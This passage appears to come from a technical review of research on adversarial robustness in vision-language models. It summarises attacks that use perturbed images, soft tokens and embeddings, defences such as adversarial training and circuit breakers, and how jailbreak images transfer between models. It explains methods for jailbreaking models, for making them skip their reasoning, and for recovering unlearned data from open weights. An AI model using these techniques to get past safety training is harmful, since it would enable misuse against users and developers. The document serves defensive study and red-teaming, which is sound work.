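LLaVA chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so the rows cannot be compared with each other. Within each row, reasoning added at most about half as much accuracy on attacked images as on clean ones. McDonald and colleagues count none of the three gains on attacked images as significant at their strict 1 percent threshold, but the gains for LLaVA and Qwen would be significant at the more usual 5 percent. Reasoning helped these models, but too little to make up for the attack, and the models with 72 and 90 billion parameters fared no better in this respect than the small one.

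### Reasoning from someone else's description

In these tests the same model processes the image and reasons about it, so it is hard to tell which step fails. McDonald and colleagues divided the work between two models. A vision-language model described each Attack-Bard photograph in words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger language model made by Anthropic, then chose a category from a list using only the description. Claude answered without extended thinking in the low-effort condition and could use up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning in the high-effort condition.

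One photograph showed an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-1.5 described the attacked version as a colorful abstract picture of a person swimming, a mistake it did not make with the clean photograph. Working from this description, Claude chose "seashore" at both levels of reasoning effort, which was a reasonable choice for a picture of a swimmer. Over the whole set, extra reasoning did not make Claude more robust when it worked from LLaVA's descriptions of attacked images.

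A model with heavy adversarial training gave a better description of the coot image, describing it as a black bird, possibly a duck. From this description, Claude chose "redshank", a different bird, at low effort and "American coot" at high effort. The additional reasoning helped once the description contained useful information.

Claude had only a description of the image to reason from, whereas a normal vision-language model can attend to the visual tokens again at every word. The experiment therefore shows that strong reasoning can't make up for a description that leaves out the bird, but it doesn't show that a single model that reads the image itself can never recover.

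### When the attacker plans for the reasoning

The attackers in Attack-Bard ignored the model's reasoning. An attacker with the model's weights can account for it, and researchers tried this before reasoning models became common. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran white-box attacks on three early vision-language models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and at most 200 steps. The questions came from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice set that requires common sense about a scene, and ScienceQA, which covers school science.

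The test included only questions that each model had answered correctly with reasoning, so accuracy with reasoning started at 100 percent. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA scored 92.2 percent on those questions when it answered directly. An attack aimed only at the letter of the final answer cut that score to 0.7 percent. When LLaVA reasoned first, the same kind of attack cut its accuracy to 36.2 percent.

A plausible explanation for this substantial gain is that the attack had to change the reasoning in order to change the answer. In 98 percent of the successful attacks on LLaVA, the written reasoning changed, although the attack's objective did not include changing it. Many of these rationales read like honest mistakes. One model, shown an altered photograph of a panda, identified the animal as a bison and explained its colors by saying that the photograph was black and white.

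Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker an objective that also rewarded making the model skip its reasoning. LLaVA's accuracy fell to 12.0 percent, and on ScienceQA it fell from 57.0 to 22.4 percent. MiniGPT4, another of the three models, fell from 16.1 to 2.9 percent on A-OKVQA, close to the 0.8 percent it scored without any reasoning. Most of the protection had depended on the attacker not targeting the reasoning.

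Another objective, which tried to corrupt the reasoning as well as the answer, gave mixed results. It lowered LLaVA's accuracy on A-OKVQA to 21.9 percent, but MiniGPT4's accuracy was 29.1 percent, higher than under the simple attack. Wang and colleagues found that the attack often changed words that didn't matter and left the decisive ones intact. So reasoning does make the attack harder, because the attacker has to alter the right words in a text that keeps changing.

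The remaining 12 percent does not measure safety, though. The attack was short, and to save time the researchers refreshed the model's written output only once every ten steps, so the attacker often worked with an outdated version of the reasoning. The models are also old. LLaVA could not reason step by step until the researchers fine-tuned it, and it may have stopped doing so more easily than a model whose developers trained it to reason at length.

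Zaremba and colleagues later found a similar weakness in text. A prompt written to shorten the model's reasoning made o1-mini considerably easier to attack, while o1-preview was more resistant. They note that developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. Wang and colleagues were less hopeful about this check, because a simple picture may need no reasoning, so there would be many false alarms.

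A developer can instead force the model to reason for a fixed length. This removes the shortcut, but the model still reasons from a corrupted image. When McDonald and colleagues fixed the number of reasoning tokens InternVL 3.5 used on Attack-Bard, it gained little from a larger number without a more robust image encoder. Unusually long reasoning can also accompany failure. In text experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often when the model had reasoned for unusually long than in typical cases, except at the lowest setting. They suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause this deliberately.

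### Newer reasoning models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested commercial models with images computed using public models as stand-ins. Each image was meant to make the commercial model describe a different picture, and another language model judged whether it did. Unless otherwise stated, pixel changes were limited to 16/255 and each rate comes from 100 image pairs.

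GPT-5 allows the most direct test of reasoning because users can set its reasoning effort. The strongest attack succeeded on 100 percent of images at low effort, 96 percent at medium and 99 percent at high. Rates this close to the maximum could hide a small benefit, but the weakest attack in the comparison also showed no clear trend, at 8, 6 and 7 percent. Two others stayed between 93 and 98 percent at every setting. None of these attacks targeted the reasoning. The strongest attack succeeded only 25 to 30 percent of the time under a stricter measure, which required the answer to contain every keyword for the planted picture. GPT-5 usually picked up the planted subject but not all its details.

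The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time against OpenAI's o3, which reasons about images as well as text. In some replies, o3 remarked on suspicious visual artifacts and then described the planted content anyway. Unlike in the weevil case, the model noticed that something was wrong with the image, but it could not tell from that what the original had shown. If the task had allowed o3 to decline, noticing the artifacts might have been enough to stop the attack.

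The same attack's success varied widely on more recent models, reaching 97 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 60 percent on GPT-6 Astra and 61 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol. With the budget reduced to 4/255, it succeeded at most 20 percent of the time on the GPT-6 models. These models are harder to attack this way, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cause may be their reasoning, their image encoders or the way they prepare an image. At the larger budget, adding two more stand-in models raised the success rates on the GPT-6 models to 73 and 75 percent, so part of their resistance came from a poor match between the stand-ins and the target, not from anything the models did after reading the image.

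Some reasoning models can also crop an image or zoom in while they work. Each new view passes through the image encoder again and produces new visual tokens, which writing more notes does not do. This can make a large difference against an attack that depends on exact positions. *SteeringFrames* (2026) studied computed frames around a picture that make Qwen2.5-VL-7B more likely to comply with harmful requests. Trimming the image to 98 percent of its width and height removed the effect, as did shifting it by two pixels. The shift left the pixel values unchanged but moved them relative to the fixed grid that the encoder uses to divide the image into patches.

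The researchers made these fixed changes before the model read the image, whereas a reasoning model that zooms in chooses its own views. A model that has already misread a picture may zoom in on the wrong part, and the enlarged view still contains the attacker's pixels. An attacker who expects cropping can also optimize one image to work across many crops and positions, so cropping is less effective against attackers who prepare for it.

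Chen and colleagues tested three models that do their visual reasoning internally, in vectors instead of words. White-box attacks at 4/255 cut their accuracy on V* from 70–73 percent to 0.3–6.3 percent. In one example, the model's internal steps for zooming and highlighting failed to recover the evidence it needed. But the internal reasoning may have contributed little to accuracy even without an attack. When the researchers replaced it with zeros, two of the three models scored exactly the same on clean V* images, and the third lost eight points.

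Qwen2.5-VL, the base model for all three, fell from 42.0 to 8.7 percent on V* under the same kind of attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model some chance to revise a wrong initial reading. That agrees with the early LLaVA results, where reasoning rescued about a third of the answers when the attacker had not planned for it. But a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the one in those LLaVA experiments, still overcame most of the advantage from reasoning.

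## Robust image encoders, and why prompts and reasoning help once they are in place

In the experiment with the baseball players, the written rule substantially slowed the attack only in Delta2-LLaVA-1.5, whose developers had trained it on attacked images. Such training changes the visual tokens, so any prompt or chain of thought works from a more accurate representation of the image.

### Adversarial training

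Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the model's average error small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Here y is the correct output for image x, and the loss L measures how far the model is from producing it. The inner maximum is the untargeted attack described earlier, and the outer minimum is the developer's reply to it. A training round has three steps:

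1. Take a batch of images and run a few PGD steps on each, against the model's current weights.
2. Update the weights so that the model does better on the attacked images.
3. Compute fresh attacks against the new weights for the next batch.

The third step, recomputing the attack images, matters most. If the images stayed the same, the model could learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to others. Recomputing them keeps training the model against attacks built for its latest version.

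Every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so the method takes a lot of compute. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Double Visual Defense* that the extra compute is often 5 to 10 times that of normal training. The method also does not guarantee robustness, because a few PGD steps only approximate the worst case and training includes no changes larger than ε.

### Three ways to apply it

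The cheapest approach retrains only the image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE, which makes the following quantity small for each training image:

max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖².

φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder and φ is the copy in training. The copy has to give an attacked picture nearly the same vectors that the original gave the clean one. This requires no labels or captions, and it leaves the vectors close to what the language model already expects. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into a finished LLaVA without retraining anything else. An older method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to sort attacked photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and did more damage to LLaVA's performance on clean images.

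FARE needs two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train CLIP. Wang and colleagues instead trained a CLIP-style encoder from scratch on attacked images, using PGD to perturb each picture to make it match the wrong caption. The encoder saw about 5.8 billion samples in three stages, ending with 336-pixel images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They call the encoder ΔCLIP, and a LLaVA built on it with ordinary training ΔLLaVA.

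The third approach attacks the whole vision-language model during instruction tuning, when it learns to answer questions about pictures. PGD changes the image to make the model mispredict the next word of the answer, and the model learns to predict the right word anyway. Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 combines this training with the ΔCLIP encoder.

Wang and colleagues compared the three approaches on captions (scored by similarity to human captions) and on questions about photographs (scored by accuracy).

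| Model | Trained on attacked images | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Nothing | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE at 4/255 | Encoder, briefly | 106.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | Encoder, from scratch | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 41.1% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Encoder from scratch, then whole model | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 52.4% |

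The clean scores make ΔLLaVA look slightly better than it should, because its encoder is larger and takes higher-resolution images than the ordinary encoder in the table. An ordinary LLaVA with the same image resolution scored 76.6 percent on the questions and ΔLLaVA scored 75.9, which is still a very small loss. The paper says its gains come at "little-to-no cost" on clean data. That description fits ΔLLaVA better than Delta2, which is more robust but scored another 11.5 points lower on captions and 5.3 lower on questions.

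Scores on captions and everyday questions also don't show all of the damage. When Schlarmann and colleagues installed the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1 to 27.6 percent. The model also reported absent objects more often, and its score on a test for this error fell from 84.5 to 76.3. An encoder trained to disregard faint changes may lose some of the fine detail needed to read small letters.

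### Where the protection stops

Targeted attacks try to make the model write the attacker's exact text. Even FARE, which takes relatively little compute to train, did well against them when the perturbations stayed within the limit used in its training. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 150 attacks of 10,000 steps each at 4/255. All succeeded against the ordinary encoder and none against FARE trained at that limit. The attack was much less successful with only 500 steps.

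FARE, the model with lighter training, was less robust to image changes larger than those used in training. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues succeeded in 65 percent of targeted attacks on FARE and 3.3 percent on Delta2, out of 60 attacks on each. We can infer little from either result about attacks that change one patch of the image without limit, because both models trained on faint changes to the whole image.

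A robust encoder also does nothing about requests that the model would have granted anyway. In a jailbreak test by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA with an unaltered image complied with 12 of 40 harmful prompts using its ordinary encoder and 13 using the FARE encoder. Optimizing the image with perturbations of up to 16/255 raised the count to 24 with the ordinary encoder but only to 15 with FARE. FARE prevented most of the increase caused by the perturbation but did not reduce compliance when the image was unaltered. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

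Robust encoders also let readable attacks through, since an encoder that works properly passes on the letters. In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested FigStep, which writes harmful instructions into an image. FigStep succeeded 36 percent of the time against LLaVA and 34 percent with a robust CLIP encoder. Their own method, ProEAT, trains the projector and the language model against jailbreaks in both images and text. It cut FigStep's success to 4 percent, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 55 to 53 percent. But Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send queries, so their results are not evidence about attacks that use gradients. Defensive prompts already work against readable attacks, so a developer has reason to use a prompt and a robust encoder together.

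### The encoder has to come first

FARE is convenient because it keeps its vectors close to CLIP's. In June 2026, Malik and colleagues argued that this also limits how robust the encoder can become. They took encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked images and captions from the web, and trained LLaVA to use their vectors. One of these encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as ordinary CLIP, so size can't explain its results.

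Under the stronger attack, at 8/255, this model averaged 41.6 on captions and answered 25.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 13.0 and 14.2 percent for FARE. On clean images, its caption average was 96.1, compared with 87.6 for FARE and 100.3 for the ordinary model. But FARE was also trained on far less attacked data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to staying close to CLIP.

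Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder needs adversarial training on captioned pictures, and that scale alone is not enough. Their best evidence comes from two versions of a larger encoder. The one trained only on web captions averaged 44.2 on attacked captions. The other, which was then adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier, averaged 32.9, so the additional training made it less useful to a language model. They also point to a classifier trained on ImageNet alone, which averaged 7.3, below FARE, but that comparison is weaker because the classifier is also smaller.

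They then tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. On clean inputs, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 percent. The tuning did not improve robustness, since both scores stayed at about zero under the stronger attack and fell under the weaker one.

Malik and colleagues suggest that fragile visual features destabilize the link between image and language. Because the encoder stayed frozen, the language model received vectors depicting the wrong scene and had to produce the caption of the right one. It could reduce its error on such examples by relying less on the picture, which would hurt it on clean images too. Freezing can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues' recipe updates the encoder slowly during this stage, but when they also tried it on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, they got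 a "completely crashed model".

When Malik and colleagues started from the robust encoder, the same training raised the caption average under the stronger attack by 1.9 points and accuracy on questions from 25.9 to 30.2 percent, but lowered the caption score on clean images by four points. These gains are much smaller than the gain from the encoder itself. Updating the encoder during this stage reduced the caption score under attack to 35.1, below its level before the training, so they recommend leaving the encoder frozen.

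### Why words might count for more in a robust model

In their ICLR 2026 paper, McDonald and colleagues extend this ordering to defenses that work while the model is answering. These defenses use more inference compute, the computation a model uses for a particular answer, through a longer prompt or more reasoning. Under the paper's Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, adding inference compute increases robustness more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input.

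A model that has learned to follow instructions and has separately learned to interpret attacked images may be able to apply a defensive rule to an attacked image, even if it has never seen the two together. A model that can't interpret attacked images understands the rule but can't apply it to the image.

The hypothesis predicts that robust models will stay ahead and also gain more than weaker models from each addition to the prompt or the reasoning. McDonald and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer effect. The hypothesis would be wrong if an addition helped every model equally or helped the weakest most.

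### Repeating the rule

In the first test, the researchers asked a model for one word, such as the shape of a ball, while using PGD to try to make it answer "cube". The rule was to follow the text that came next if the image conflicted with it, and that text stated that the ball is round. They repeated the statement up to five times and counted the PGD steps until the attack succeeded. The table gives averages over 12 attacks on the shape, color and texture of objects in four images, at a budget of 64/255.

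| Model | No rule | Stated once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

Delta2 differs greatly from the other two, and most of the difference comes from stating the rule at all. The further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is not much bigger than the standard error of each average (8 to 10 steps), so it is unclear how much the repetition adds.

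Part of this pattern could come from measuring the rule's effect in steps. If the rule set every attacker back by the same amount, it would add more steps on a robust model, where each step gains less, even if that model followed the rule no better than any other. But if progress is steady and every attack starts equally far from its goal, the setback would lengthen all the attacks by the same proportion. The steps rose 2.5-fold on Delta2 and only 1.2-fold on LLaVA, which suggests that the rule itself has a stronger effect on the robust model.

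The limit of 100 steps, by contrast, may make Delta2's averages too low, because McDonald and colleagues seem to have counted failed attacks as 100 steps. In one variant with 24 attacks, 23 failures counted this way and one success at step 66 would give the reported average of 98.6 and standard error of 1.4.

They also tested whether any extra text would have the same effect, by replacing the repeated statement with random tokens. On Delta2, this raised the count from 15.5 steps to between 18.0 and 37.5, with no clear trend. The effect is smaller and more erratic than the rule's, and the control covers only one attack on one image, run twice.

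With a smaller budget, the rule began to help the less robust models. At 16/255, it raised the number of steps needed against FARE from 18.8 to 27.2, although both figures are uncertain by about 7. Delta2 withstood every attack at this budget with or without the rule, so its results can't show whether the rule helped. McDonald and colleagues take the FARE result as support for their hypothesis, because a smaller change leaves the image closer to what the model saw in training. A prompt also had more effect at a smaller budget in the toy example, where the explanation doesn't involve training data.

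The test is of limited use to a developer. Its rule contains the correct answer, which a developer would not normally know, and a model could obey the rule by ignoring the picture. The test also measures only how much longer an attack takes. Going from 25 steps to 63 adds very little work for an attacker, considering that Qi and colleagues ran 5,000.

How the attacked images look may matter more in practice. Against ordinary LLaVA, PGD succeeded with noise that left the ball round. Against Delta2, it had to make the ball look like a cube, and the resemblance had to be even stronger when the prompt included the rule. An attacker who wants the picture to look innocent can't easily use such a visible change, although a user jailbreaking their own assistant can.

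### Chain of thought on Attack-Bard

The second test uses Attack-Bard, the 200 perturbed photographs on which o1-v gained only about seven points from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues gave the two robust LLaVA models the same task as ordinary LLaVA. Reasoning raised FARE-LLaVA-1.5's score on the attacked photographs from 56.0 to 65.5 percent, and Delta2's from 62.0 to 73.0. Both gains are significant at the researchers' 1 percent threshold, unlike ordinary LLaVA's.

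Delta2's gain exceeds LLaVA's by 4.5 points, or nine of the 200 photographs. A difference that small could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that the robust models gained more.

Delta2 scored 62.0 percent on both the clean and the attacked photographs without reasoning, and 72.5 percent on the clean ones with it. Because the perturbations hardly affected Delta2, reasoning also added about ten points on the attacked photographs, whereas the perturbations had roughly halved the benefit of reasoning for ordinary LLaVA. This suggests that the encoder counters the attack, and reasoning then helps as it would with any picture.

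The robust models' resistance to attack came with lower scores on clean photographs, where ordinary LLaVA with reasoning scored almost ten points above Delta2. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary model.

### Long reasoning after repairing the encoder

LLaVA is not a reasoning model, so the third test used InternVL 3.5, the model that had checked for the weevil's snout and reported it absent. McDonald and colleagues applied FARE to its encoder, using one machine with four GPUs, and left its language model unchanged. In the test with a fixed number of reasoning tokens, longer reasoning significantly improved the FARE version's performance on Attack-Bard, but not the original's. On the weevil photograph, the FARE version mentioned the snout 28 times, compared with four for the original.

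This is the cleanest of the three tests because the two versions differ only in the encoder. The researchers also averaged 30 runs, which removes most of the randomness in the model's answers. Averaging doesn't make up for the small sample, since every run used the same 200 photographs.

One result from the same experiment fits the hypothesis less well. Among encoders trained with different budgets, those trained with small ones, such as 4/255, had higher accuracy on attacked images before any real reasoning, yet reasoning improved them less. If the hypothesis always held, they should have gained the most. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the gains that reasoning could have brought. These encoders had also lost more accuracy on clean images, which may have limited how much reasoning could help.

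The attackers made Attack-Bard without access to the repaired InternVL. In the repeated-rule test, the attacker had gradients, but the models wrote no reasoning. So neither experiment tested how a robust reasoning model fares against an attacker who optimizes an image through both the encoder and the chain of thought, as Wang, Han and colleagues did with early models.

### Other groups and larger models

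Two of the five researchers who proposed the hypothesis, Bartoldson and Kailkhura, also helped build Delta2, the model that produced its most striking results. In the captioning experiment by Malik and colleagues, which is the closest thing to an outside check, prompt changes the attacker didn't know about helped more on robust encoders, as the hypothesis predicts.

It is also uncertain how the results carry over to much larger models. On text classification, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but that they learned from fewer examples in adversarial training. The second finding would favor applying the method to large models, but the compute needed to train them counts against it. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) found that extra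 compute improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

McDonald and colleagues propose adversarial training or fine-tuning of frontier models as future work. Because this reduces performance on clean images, they don't recommend it for every model and consider it most relevant to those meant for security applications. The InternVL experiment changed only the encoder of a 20-billion-parameter model, which suggests that starting with the encoder would take less compute.

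## What access the attacker needs: embeddings, open weights and closed models

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's weights to compute gradients. How much these attacks threaten a particular product depends on what access its attackers have. Attackers who can insert vectors directly into the language model have the most power, and those who have the weights but must work through an image have somewhat less. Attackers of a closed model can usually only upload images and read the replies, so they tend to compute the images on a different model first.

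### Vectors that no text can produce

Soft tokens are not restricted to the vocabulary as words are, and they give an attacker much more freedom than an image does. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the 576 visual tokens contain 576 × 5,120 = 2,949,120 numbers, but the model computes all of them from 338,688 pixel values. Changing the pixels can therefore move the vectors in at most 338,688 independent directions, about 11 percent of those available to an attacker who sets the vectors directly. A perturbation budget restricts the attacker further, to vectors that images nearly identical to the original would produce.

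Soft tokens can also have a much larger norm (vector length) than ordinary embeddings. When Zaremba and colleagues optimized them against OpenAI's reasoning models, the norm grew to more than 1,000 times that of the original embeddings. A likely reason is that each layer of a typical language model adds a correction to the vector it receives. These corrections hardly change a very large vector, so the attacker's input passes through all the layers nearly intact. An attacker can't do this to the same degree with an image, because pixel values have a maximum, and so does the length of the vectors that an encoder can compute from them.

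With no limit on the norm of the soft tokens, the attack success rate quickly approached 100 percent as the researchers allowed more of them. They therefore also ran a capped version that shrank the vectors back to the average length of a word embedding every few steps. With the cap, more reasoning helped the model resist, but attacks with enough tokens still often succeeded. The model was most vulnerable when its own task was fairly hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

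The researchers optimized the tokens on one set of problems and tested them on another, so the vectors had to encode something like a general instruction rather than one wrong answer. Even a single capped token ended up relatively far from the embedding of any real word, so a filter that looks for suspicious words would have nothing to compare it with.

Zaremba and colleagues suggest that soft tokens might give an upper bound on how often an attacker could succeed. For unrestricted tokens that bound is close to 100 percent, which doesn't help a defender much. Capped tokens gave lower success rates, but those rates are upper bounds only if no better optimization would find more successful attacks. The researchers were less confident of that because the cap made the optimization harder.

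### What open weights allow

Anyone can write soft tokens into a model that they run themselves. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did this with several open-weight language models of about seven billion parameters. They left the weights unchanged and added a few vectors, in some cases only one, to a harmful request. As in the image attacks, they optimized these vectors to make the model produce the opening of a compliant reply, and they set no limit on the vectors' size.

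They had each model write replies at several points during the optimization and counted an attack as successful if any reply was harmful. By this count, the attack succeeded on every request for every model, except on Vicuna, where a single vector reached 99.4 percent. The counting rule affects the results, because in one comparison, trying the attack repeatedly during the optimization raised the success rate from 68.5 to 100 percent. A set of vectors optimized on half of a collection of harmful requests also worked on nearly all of the other half.

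The attack can also recover information that a developer has tried to remove. One of the models Schwinn and colleagues tested was a Llama 2 that its developers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They extracted significantly more about the books with embedding attacks than with direct questions.

An attacker can feed any embeddings they like to a model with open weights, because they run the software themselves. Zaremba and colleagues call soft tokens an "unrealistic attack model" because no ordinary public interface accepts embeddings, but that objection holds only for closed models that customers reach through a website or an API.

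A user with the weights can also remove the safety training by fine-tuning, so a defense against soft tokens alone wouldn't secure an open model. Schwinn and colleagues found that the embedding attack succeeded at least as often as fine-tuning and needed less compute. It therefore reduces the compute needed for misuse but doesn't make anything possible that wasn't possible before.

For image attacks, open weights can give an attacker white-box access to a model that somebody else is running. Suppose a company builds a web-browsing assistant on an open vision-language model. An outsider can't access the company's servers, but can download the same weights, use full gradients to compute an adversarial image, and post it where the assistant will load it. The attack is less certain to work if the outsider doesn't know the company's system prompt or how it preprocesses images.

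### The circuit-breaker re-test

For closed models, embedding attacks are still useful as a stress test. For example, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a well-known defense that retrains a model to divert its internal vectors away from those that lead to harmful text. The original tests included an attack on the input embeddings, which succeeded 15.7 percent of the time against a defended Mistral model and 9.6 percent against a defended Llama 3.

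In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found those figures suspicious. In other fields, continuous attacks with no limit on their size should succeed every time. They conceded that this might not carry over exactly to language models, but they took a success rate near 10 percent as a sign of a weak attack more than a strong defense. They repeated the test with three changes and no further tuning.

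| Attack on the defended model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Steps use only the sign of the gradient, and start from a meaningful sentence | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request instead of one | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes fixed faults in the attack. The original optimizer was very sensitive to its step size. It also started from a row of "x" tokens, and the model tended to write the attacker's opening words and then continue with more x's.

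The third change also meant that one harmful reply out of 20 was now enough to count as a success. If every reply had an independent 16 percent chance of being harmful, 20 replies would include at least one harmful reply 97 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide because real chances differ between requests, but it shows that a low rate per reply offers little protection against an attacker who can try again. The 57.2 and 51.7 percent figures better show how much the defense itself had weakened.

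Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100 percent attack success rate on three models without circuit breakers. Because every model failed, with or without the defense, the test can't show whether circuit breakers made the attack harder. It does refute the claim that the defended models could withstand such attacks, and they recommend it as a "sanity check" for that purpose.

The circuit-breaker paper also tested the defense with images. Under a PGD attack, a defended LLaVA-NeXT was significantly more robust than the original model with a safety prompt that told it to avoid harmful responses. This is consistent with retraining protecting a model better than instructions do. Schwinn and Geisler retested only the two language models, so they didn't refute the image result, but it needs a similar retest before anyone relies on it.

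### Training on embedding attacks

Because attacks on embeddings take little compute, developers can use them in training. Adversarial training against text attacks is slow because every training example requires searching through possible words. In continuous adversarial training, the developer takes a few gradient steps on the embeddings, then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. Schwinn and other researchers proposed the method in 2024.

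Several groups have since built on it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some attacks made of real words while keeping the running time similar, and introduces WARDEN, which gives the hardest attacks more weight in training. Other work perturbs the vectors in the model's middle layers instead of its input. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) takes this approach, with a method meant to make training more efficient.

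This training is mainly meant to stop jailbreaks written in ordinary text, but it isn't obvious why it should, because the model is trained on vectors that match no words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for a simplified model, a linear transformer that learns a task from examples in its prompt. For that model, the bound on error under text attacks falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. Real language models are far from linear, so the result gives a reason to expect some benefit but can't predict its size.

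*SecPO* (October 2026) reported a case in which the method did harm. The task was defending against prompt injection, where text the model should treat as data contains an instruction to do something else. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the reply that ignored the injected instruction. In one condition, they also optimized ten embedding vectors per example, for five or ten steps, to push the model toward the wrong reply.

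They tried six versions, after which injections succeeded between 2.2 and 7.0 percent of the time. Ordinary training on fixed examples had already reduced the rate to 1.8 percent, which left little room for improvement, but all six versions did worse. Five or ten steps may also be too few to find attacks worth learning from. For now, embedding attacks look better established as a way to test a model than as a general way to protect one.

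### Jailbreak images rarely transferred

An attacker who has neither the weights nor a way to submit embeddings has to rely on transfer. In 2024 there was good reason to expect this to work, because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and optimized text jailbreaks had transferred from open models to ChatGPT and its competitors.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. They optimized a single image to make a model comply with many harmful requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the replies were. The attack always worked on the model the image was optimized for, in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not its language model had safety training.

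The same images had almost no effect on any other model, even one that shared an image encoder or a language model with the model attacked. Optimizing one image against eight models at once jailbroke all eight about as quickly as it would have jailbroken one, but it didn't make the image work better on models outside that set.

The researchers found transfer only to near-copies of the attacked model. On those that had started from identical weights and then trained on additional data, the score rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the attacked model. In another test, the attack lost most of its effect on a later checkpoint of the same model, taken after two more passes through the training data. Attacking eight near-copies together produced strong transfer to most of the remaining ones. One target that still resisted had the same starting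 weights, but its developers had trained the connecting network on its own before training it together with the language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues made a serious effort to create transferable jailbreak images with standard methods, on open models of a few billion parameters, and failed. They stress that this result doesn't rule out such images.

### Why internal vectors don't carry over

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proposes an explanation: an attack transfers if it changes the data that both models read, and usually fails to transfer if it changes one model's internal vectors. The paper illustrates this with two networks that give identical answers to every input.

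Let the first network turn an input x into an internal vector φ(x) of H numbers, and let its output be w · φ(x), where w is a list of H weights. The second network is the same except that it stores its vectors in rotated form, and rotates its weights to match. Any change to x has the same effect on both networks. Now add a vector δ to the internal vectors instead. The effect is

w · δ on the first network, and w · (Qδ) on the second,

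where Q is the rotation. The attacker's best choice for the first network is to point δ along w. A random rotation turns it in some unrelated direction, and the share of the effect that survives is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average size is about √(2/(πH)). For vectors of 5,120 numbers, that comes to 1.1 percent, and half the time the effect has the wrong sign.

The researchers acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments follow the same pattern. They optimized 80 soft tokens to jailbreak one language model, and these almost never worked in other models with vectors of the same length. They then fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved 13 versions, whose internal vectors pointed in nearly the same directions. Soft tokens transferred consistently between those versions. This matters for open weights because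 many products run lightly fine-tuned copies of the same few models.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a vision-language model more like a change to its internal vectors than like text. Each model's projector converts the image into vectors for the language model, in a format specific to that model. When they compared how different models represented 100 test images just after the projector, no two models' representations were alike. Text jailbreaks, which bypass the projector, did transfer between vision-language models, with success rates from 0 to 100 percent.

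### What changed by 2026

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since made jailbreak images that transfer better. They computed a single image on one open model and tested it on five others with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The average attack success rate rose from 6.0 percent with no attack to 52.2 percent. With an image made by the older method of Qi and colleagues, the rate was 5.6 percent, in line with what Schaeffer and colleagues had found.

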